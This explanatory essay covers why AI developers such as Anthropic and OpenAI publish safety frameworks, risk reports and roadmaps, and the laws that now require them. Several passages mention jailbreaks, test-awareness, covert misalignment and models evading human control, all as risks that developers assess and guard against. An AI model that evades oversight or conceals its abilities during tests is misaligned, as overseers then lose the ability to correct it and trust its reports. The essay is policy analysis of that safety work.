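# Why AI developers publish safety and strategy plans, and how publication affects competition

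## What do AI developers publish about safety and strategy?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (founded by Elon Musk). These companies publish documents about the dangers of their own products, describing what they test for, what safeguards they will apply, and how they expect to build much more powerful systems safely. The documents mostly concern catastrophes. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, harm counts as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

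AI developers publish four kinds of documents about safety and strategy. Safety frameworks set rules for the developer's own conduct. Strategy documents, often essays by a chief executive, combine forecasts with arguments about what the company and everyone else should do. Reports give findings about particular models or about a company's risk as a whole. Safety roadmaps list goals, usually with dates. These goals are ambitions, so a company that misses one hasn't broken a promise, as it would by ignoring a rule in its safety framework.

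### Safety frameworks

A safety framework ties tests for dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a developer will apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): the five named above, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. None of the twelve is Chinese. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight name conditions under which they would halt development. The frameworks vary a good deal. Cohere's deals largely with familiar harms such as malware and unlawful discrimination, while xAI's relies more than most on numerical test scores.

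Senior management controls the text. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. Readers include regulators, customers, rivals and the employees who must follow the policy. California and the European Union now require large developers to publish some kind of framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI meet that requirement largely through separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

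Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0 when METR made its comparison in December 2025.

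### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to apply a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold. This lets a company commit to safeguards for a model that does not yet exist without slowing work on models that are still harmless.

OpenAI's rule on biological weapons, for example, begins with a threat model, an account of how its product could lead to severe harm. The company fears that people without specialist skill will use a model to make a known pathogen or toxin, making terrorist attacks more likely and more frequent. OpenAI derives its "High" threshold from this threat model. A model reaches the threshold if it gives "novices", meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

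OpenAI counts a model's help only if it goes beyond what a novice could have got from the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared new models with those on the market today, each one would look harmless as soon as a rival's model could give the same advice.

Developers then test their models, using several kinds of evidence. OpenAI evaluates models during development and again before release, and tries to draw out their full ability. METR describes question sets that biologists help write, where the model's answers are graded against experts' answers. It also describes uplift trials, which measure how much access to a model helps novices with a task. Anthropic has tested whether a model can automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

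At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff that recommends what level of safeguard a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and outsiders have no vote.

If a model is rated "High", OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and have safeguards against misuse in place before anyone outside the company can use it. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can carry out the whole process of engineering a biological threat without human intervention. In that case, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

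Whether the "if" condition has been met has proved hard to settle in practice, although the process is close to mechanical on paper. Anthropic (2026) conceded this in February when it announced the third version of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available. When the company could not tell, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. In May 2025 it had switched on the set it calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level 3"), which includes classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous material.

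The "then" part of an if-then commitment can be unfinished too. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical ability at cyberattack in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did have that ability. *Path to Astra* names it as the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold, because with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework lists no safeguards for that level and contains only a promise to halt until such a list exists. According to Constantin, OpenAI began rewriting the framework after Astra came near the threshold, so it was still working out the safeguards when it was close to needing them. Constantin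 also reports that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed lists of safeguards for future models, which it now considers too rigid. For each threshold, version 3.4 of its policy lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic accepts that it cannot promise to meet the recommendations alone, and this position replaced its earlier commitment to pause. The plans and recommendations can differ widely. For example, one threshold concerns models that could replace the few hundred world-leading specialists whose skill a well-funded team would need to design a new biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to steal the model or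 reliably bypass its safeguards, which it expects would take much stronger security.

### Strategy documents

A strategy document is looser in form. Its author is usually a chief executive or founder, and its readers are legislators, the press, potential recruits and the heads of rival companies. The clearest recent example is Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that he and others founded the company on the theory that a careful developer at the front of the field can lead the rest by example. He then argues that AI is now advancing too fast to steer safely, and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing, meaning limits on the speed of frontier development.

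Little of this is binding. Essays have no change log, and a new opinion doesn't need board approval. But an essay can announce decisions that take effect immediately. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Amodei had used the essay to say that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic didn't have to cite an earlier rule in its framework to do this, and it states in the policy that it remains free to pause in circumstances its commitments do not cover.

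OpenAI has published shorter papers that fall between strategy and rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use. It calls this an aspiration and offers "initial guidelines". *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes that contain a model during research to monitoring after release.

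### Reports on models and on overall risk

Developers have long released each new model with a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. Each report covers all of its released models and some that only its staff use, including any that do large-scale research without human direction.

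Each of Anthropic's risk reports must describe the threats considered, the test evidence, the safeguards and how well they work, and the company's estimate of the remaining risk. It must also explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that a model adds little to the dangers rivals' models already pose (its marginal risk), it must openly compare itself with those rivals. Anthropic must also report where its practice has departed from what the last report described and which roadmap goals it missed.

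Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, presents its section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, as an argument with eight numbered claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from already known misalignment is low. The section then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

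However, these findings come from an interested party. Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must also approve it. At least 200 employees see the full report, while the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic must disclose each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. It must bring in an outside reviewer if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that readers of the public version could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also request an outside review at any time.

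### Safety roadmaps

A safety roadmap is a public list of goals that a developer sets for itself and then reports on. Anthropic has had one since February 2026. All full-time staff, the board and the trust get the full version, and everyone else gets a redacted one. Anthropic says it publishes the roadmap because a public target helps departments work together on something that brings in no revenue, and because other developers may borrow the goals or publish their own.

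The October 2026 edition has five dated goals. By January 2027, for instance, the company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to be using AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage or odd behaviour by staff or models. By July 2027, it aims to have made most of a long list of security improvements.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in which the company assesses its own progress, reports both successes and shortfalls so far. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method of breaking its own biological-weapons classifiers that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays for finding weaknesses. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, and finished in October 2026. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two where the outside contests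 had taken weeks or months. But Anthropic moved the first deadline for its experimental security projects from May to September. It also retired its goal for alignment, the work of making sure that models do not cause harm of their own accord, after doing less of the planned testing than it had intended. The roadmap then had no dated alignment goal.

### From the 2018 charter to the documents of 2026

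The earliest of these texts were statements of principle. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building human-level AI first. In August 2022, OpenAI published a plan for alignment research, which was to train models on human feedback, train models to help people judge other models' work, and eventually have AI do alignment research itself. Neither text set thresholds or named a safeguard that a particular test result would trigger.

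Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Revisions since then have mostly replaced detailed requirements with judgement. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

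Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite added roadmaps and risk reports, and the company issued four more versions by July. Two of them redefined the threshold for automated AI research, which the company admits has been hard to specify. The threshold is now reached if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, or is about to, and automation is probably one of the reasons. It is also reached if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.

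### Plans, methods and capability data

A published plan shows rivals what a developer intends to do. A competitor that reads Anthropic's framework learns which AI abilities would lead Anthropic to add safeguards or delay a release, but gets no help in building anything.

Publishing safety methods helps competitors. Amodei argues that other companies can adopt a technical safety advance once its inventor has published it, and Anthropic reports that some have installed classifiers against biological weapons much like its own. A rival that copies a working safeguard saves the cost of inventing it and may also be able to release a powerful model sooner.

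Capability data show how good a developer's models are, or how fast they are improving. OpenAI published such data in its August notice about Astra, which it justified as transparency towards the public and people who work on security. In November it went further with *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how its models' perplexity has changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Competitors can't learn from such a record how to build the models, but they can see how fast they must improve to keep up. Some may instead take it as a warning.

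A document's title doesn't reliably show which of these it contains. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, has evidence of what the company's models can do, a long appendix on how it monitors them, and a section on its plans.

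## Why do developers say they publish, and what other motives are likely?

No law required a safety framework when Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, so the company must have had its own reasons. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic described it as an internal procedure for investigating and reducing risk, a way to tell the public about its plans, and a prototype that other companies and perhaps regulators could borrow. When Anthropic replaced that policy with a looser one in February 2026, it listed four effects it had originally hoped for and judged how each had turned out.

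Anthropic hoped to pressure itself with a written policy that would make its staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and it considers this a success. For example, it built increasingly accurate classifiers against chemical and biological weapons to meet its ASL-3 standard, at what it calls a reasonable cost to the business. It also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which developers copy or outdo each other's safety practices, and to give lawmakers something to build on. It thinks this worked too, and points to similar frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and to later rules in California, New York and the European Union.

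Anthropic mostly failed to persuade other companies and governments to act. It had expected that when a model crossed a capability threshold, it would apply safeguards itself and use its test results to convince others to do the same. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case. It had also expected governments to recognize the danger by the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone. Instead, it says, politics turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. It cites RAND, a research institute, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

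Anthropic could achieve the successes on this list alone or with little sacrifice from others, while the goals it failed to achieve would have required real sacrifices from rivals or governments. Anthropic also had a reason to dwell on the failures, because it used them to justify giving up its old commitments in the same announcement.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. Speaking for himself, he lists three original goals: to make developers work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulation could later require, and to build common knowledge about the risks and what might reduce them. He says that none of these needed an unbreakable promise, and that a long voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. Critics often assumed it was, and attacked the policies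 as unrealistic.

Karnofsky based his second goal, the testbed, on the view that legislators worry about slowing the industry down and so find it much easier to require something developers already do. He hoped voluntary practice would become the minimum if politicians took AI risk seriously, and thought it might be the best available if they didn't. By 2026, several laws required developers to have some kind of framework, but he knew of no law close to passing that would require specific, ambitious safeguards or a halt in development.

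He is more positive about common knowledge than his employer, Anthropic. He thinks that as models did better on tests of dangerous abilities, developers acknowledged more risk and spent more on safeguards, and that Anthropic published more about its risks than it otherwise would have. Anthropic applied a harder test by asking whether its evidence had led others to act.

### How a public goal can change a company from the inside

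Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help its maker has tried to block. Stopping them takes more than a good classifier. Engineers have to build it into the systems that serve customers, keep it cheap to run, and update it whenever those systems change. Someone has to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks and decide which customers get an exemption. Partner companies that offer the model on their own platforms have to run the same protections. The people who do these jobs work in different departments, with other priorities and their own ideas about what is dangerous. If each of them decides alone whether to do the work, some won't, and a single gap may be enough to let an attacker through.

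When a company publishes a goal, every employee learns that the leadership supports it and knows that colleagues have learned this too, so nobody has to argue from scratch that it matters. One person then tracks the goal across departments. At Anthropic, this is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who takes part in decisions that could weaken the protections. An employee who wants to do something that endangers the goal meets resistance, and the dispute may go to more senior people. If the company still falls short, the failure embarrasses it, annoys its leaders, and affects performance reviews.

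Much of this would work with an internal memo. Publication adds the embarrassment and makes it harder for a developer to retreat quietly, because outsiders can compare the old text with the new one.

Karnofsky believes that, in the few areas the classifiers cover, Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks better than they would have without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. He is less sure that the result was worth all the effort.

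He also describes how a report can restrain later decisions. When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. To write it, staff collected information from across the company, which showed them where their case was weakest. Since then, when people have proposed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. Having to explain a change that adds risk makes it a little more awkward without ruling it out, which Karnofsky considers about the right amount of pressure.

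The results on security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and focus on protecting model weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a model. Much of this work aimed to limit how quickly data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy such large files unnoticed. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it took attention away from duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed that even a skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the limits on data transfer.

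Karnofsky says that goals that were out of reach did harm by removing the urgency of the earlier work. Employees generally understood the policy's higher levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without a pause, or something close to it, that could last for years. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline never came.

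The same goals put pressure on the people who judged the models. If they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop, which would have badly hurt the company. Karnofsky felt strong pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but a commitment that discourages honest measurement undermines the test that is supposed to trigger it. He concluded that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner may do better chasing a personal best than a world record.

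All of this is one insider's testimony, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have acted without a policy but with the same customers, officials and news about AI misuse. It would help to compare Anthropic with a similar developer that had no framework, or to compare the dangers its framework covered with those it left out, but Karnofsky does neither. He also has a stake in the answer, because the successes he reports support an idea he helped invent and the failures support the revision he led. Still, he admits to his own mistakes, and he gives the kind of small details that only an insider could know, such as colleagues worrying about the next report.

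### The case for writing a plan down

Outsiders were asking for published plans before safety frameworks existed. In December 2022, Rob Bensinger wrote *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable AI. OpenAI had recently published its plan to use AI systems to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan but praised the company for having one and publishing it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

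They valued writing a plan because it makes a company put its crucial assumptions in one place, even though they didn't expect events to follow the plan. Staff can then see whether any assumptions conflict and, when new evidence undermines one, work out which other beliefs and policies have to change. A company can miss both problems if its researchers each carry part of the strategy in their heads. Soares guessed that Anthropic and DeepMind were in roughly that position, with various people holding different plans and no agreement between them. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan at all. Bensinger hadn't shown the post to either company and said he hoped these guesses were wrong.

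Publication also brings in critics. Bensinger thought it would be healthy for researchers to debate the plans and for organizations to compete, in a sense, to have the sanest one. In reply, one reader spent about two hours listing assumptions that OpenAI's plan seemed to need. For example, working by trial and error assumes either that the plan is very unlikely to fail or that clear warning signs will come before a failure. Using AI assistants for alignment research assumes that they won't speed up the development of more powerful AI just as much, or that there will be time to finish the alignment work anyway. The reader also couldn't tell whether the plan belonged to OpenAI as a whole or only to its alignment team.

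Bensinger accepted two reasons for leaving parts of a plan vague. If a company describes a good but strange-sounding idea without room to justify it, readers may dismiss it and be harder to persuade later. And if a plan depends on the company's private understanding of how to build powerful AI, publishing the details could help others build it. He would still have welcomed a plan that left those parts vague, as long as it contained more than an intention to build the technology and be careful with it.

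Bensinger offered no evidence that a written plan had changed any company's decisions. Karnofsky's experience with the 2025 safeguards report gives Bensinger's argument some support, since writing it exposed weaknesses. But that report described protections already in place, which are much easier to check than a plan for systems that don't yet exist.

### Reassuring customers and officials

Companies talk less about the commercial and political benefits of publishing. The role of officials is fairly clear, because they asked for these documents. *Scaling AI Safely*, an early assessment of the frameworks by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reports that Britain's AI Safety Institute asked developers about their policies ahead of the international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection AI, a smaller developer, all published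 documents before the meeting. When a government is asking and competitors are answering, a company has a reason to publish something regardless of the effect on its internal incentives, because silence could look like a bad sign.

There is less evidence about customers, and it comes mainly from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It concerns a dispute with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the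 dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

So Anthropic believes that its reputation affects its sales, which makes reassuring customers a plausible motive for publishing safety documents. But the warning is about losing customers over a dispute with the government. It isn't evidence that customers read safety frameworks, or that Anthropic wrote one to please them.

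### Shaping the law, or forestalling it

Anthropic says openly that one of its motives is to influence the law. The particular bills that companies support are more informative, because their terms are specific and some favour the companies.

In August 2025, while California was considering rules for frontier developers, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without making anyone safer. In the letter, OpenAI asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had accepted certain other arrangements. PYMNTS reports that these included the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, which OpenAI had just announced it would sign. The company argued that the code already contained many of the requirements California was considering.

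Under such a rule, work that OpenAI was already doing for Europe would also have satisfied California. That is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to limit duplicate obligations, but weaker evidence that it wanted to avoid scrutiny, since the European code also imposes requirements.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, tied publication to a more direct benefit. According to PPC Land, the bill would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its model if the developer had published reports on safety and transparency and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In April, Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI supported the bill.

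Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. According to Fortune (2026), it would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, set up a state system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. OpenAI's preferred bill, SB 3444, also called for public documents, but it rewarded developers for publishing them with protection from lawsuits. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was very weak and unlikely to pass. In July, Illinois enacted a third bill, SB 315, which requires developers to publish frameworks, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

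OpenAI's support for SB 3444 shows that it was willing to accept legal protection in return for publishing. But the bill can't be why OpenAI began to publish, because the company released its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, more than two years before the bill existed. OpenAI's position has also moved, and in August 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted California to regulate more. Some critics separately suspect that large developers seek rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

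Almost since the first frameworks appeared, people have suspected that companies publish them to prevent regulation. The Federation of American Scientists warned that developers who appeared safety-conscious could make laws seem less necessary, and that policymakers might rely too much on self-regulation. It offered no evidence that any company intended this. It also thought the frameworks did more good than harm and should be encouraged, as long as nobody treated them as a substitute for public policy.

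Several governments have since passed laws that require frameworks, so voluntary publication has not simply prevented regulation. Anthropic counts those laws among its policy's successes. But voluntary documents may have influenced what the laws contain. If legislators are most willing to require what companies already do, as Karnofsky says, then companies' choices help determine how demanding the law is. A developer could support such a law because it wants the industry to be safer, because it already has a framework and the law will cost it little, or for both reasons, and its support alone doesn't show which.

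### Reputation

A reputation for safety can help a company in many ways, including in hiring. Anthropic features its own prominently on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. There it tells investors that it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It calls this structure consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. It also says on the cover that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of its directors.

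These arrangements have legal force, so they are more than advertising. But Anthropic evidently expects investors to care about its safety commitments, or at least thinks they need to know about them.

Critics think Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement against the company's "safety" branding. The signatories say Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could concentrate power and escape human control, yet is racing to build it first. Later that month, Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the company was losing allies in the movement that had helped create it.

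The gap critics describe between what Anthropic warns about and what it builds is publicly documented, and they question whether the company deserves its image. Their complaint doesn't settle why Anthropic publishes, because a sincere company can still benefit from a good reputation, and promises can lead even an insincere company to improve its safeguards. Anthropic has also held to some positions that hurt it, such as refusing the Pentagon's terms, which lost it government business. A company that cared only about its image with powerful customers would have found it easier to agree, although the refusal may have improved Anthropic's image with others.

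### What publishing costs

The most obvious risk of publishing goals is public embarrassment if the company misses them, and Karnofsky's account of internal pressure depends on that risk. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it had to defend itself to people who had read the earlier version as a firm promise to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, also describe the old rule as a commitment to pause. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepts that the company was responsible for giving a stronger impression.

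Publishing a rule also makes it harder for a company to change it. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. He thinks some of this friction is useful but that there was too much, because the field changes so fast that a company can be bound to a rule that no longer helps. Anthropic responded by moving its plans into its safety roadmap as softer goals, which may also put less pressure on the company to act. Karnofsky calls this an open question but is fairly optimistic. The roadmap's first results are mixed, with one goal met early and another retired.

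Legal exposure is harder to measure. If a developer writes that a model may be dangerous, anyone who later sues can quote that statement. Under a law like SB 3444, publishing a report would have helped a company qualify for protection. But if the report described a danger and the company went ahead without addressing it, a plaintiff could have used the report to argue that the company had been reckless. Investors can also bring claims against a company that sells shares to the public if its statements mislead them, which gives it a reason to describe its safety work cautiously and sometimes to say less. Anthropic lists legal compliance, privacy, public safety and the protection of intellectual property among its reasons for removing passages from the public versions of its risk reports.

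Publishing can also create political risk. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its public positions, stated values and executives' remarks had drawn criticism from influential politicians. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company said that it might face investigations, enforcement that rivals in a similar position would escape, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. It still expects to keep speaking out. These warnings cover everything Anthropic says in public, so they don't show how much political risk comes from a safety framework alone. The filing also spends about 94 of its roughly 300 pages on risks, which companies do partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. However, Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon had already shown that some of the danger was real.

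Outside review creates another difficulty. A reviewer that has seen a full risk report can publish a harsh verdict, and Karnofsky notes that the company has little recourse if it thinks the verdict is unfair. The reviewer has credibility because it was chosen by the company and has no financial interest in the result. The company can't easily respond in public, because the disagreement may depend on details it has to keep secret.

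Some of those details would help competitors copy a safeguard and could show an attacker where to look for weaknesses. A plan can also reveal commercial information, such as which technical approach a company expects to succeed. Developers can remove such passages, but outsiders then have less information for judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

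## What must developers publish by law?

California made safety frameworks compulsory in September 2025 by enacting Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state acted partly because legislators found that, although the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, not every developer's reporting was consistent or complete enough to protect the public. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules.

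In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. He then asked a group of experts to propose a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 instead lets each company decide most of its own safety rules, but requires it to publish and follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Officials may lock in bad rules if they write detailed ones too early, but waiting may leave the public exposed.

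### What California requires

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish on its website a framework explaining how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

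The frameworks must address "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers can disregard the risk from information that the public can already get elsewhere, but another AI model of the same general kind, such as a rival's chatbot, doesn't count as a source.

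A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model. In the report, large developers must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. A system card can serve as this report, so companies that already published detailed ones had little new to write.

Other information goes only to officials. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports through the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will give the legislature and governor an annual report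 with combined, anonymized information about incidents.

Developers may remove material from their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, which lets investigators compare it with the public version.

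A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the act requires, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The act excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

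New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law, but an amendment made the two more similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

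The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will then have to file disclosures with the state, publish documents on risk management and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. The largest companies will have the most duties. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new state office will be able to make rules. New York could therefore ask for more detail without passing another law, while SB 53 gives California's agencies much less power to do so.

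Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

In Europe, the AI Act places extra legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Code of Practice sets out a way to meet those duties, and companies choose whether to sign it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is meant to help them, and anyone may copy it. It draws mainly on the code's safety and security chapter.

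OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a signatory applies the code. OpenAI describes it as a public summary of its European safety and security framework. California, by contrast, requires a company to publish the framework itself, apart from permitted redactions. OpenAI records its risk assessments for each covered model in a "Model Report". It will update the report if its reasons for considering the risk acceptable no longer hold, and will decide every six months whether its most capable models need a new report. It may skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

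### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by writing a compliance document and keeping their older policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework explains how Anthropic evaluates and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident.

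Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to telling the public more than SB 53 requires. The policy's regular risk reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. Under the law, the company could confidentially send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, and publish nothing about those risks until it released a model.

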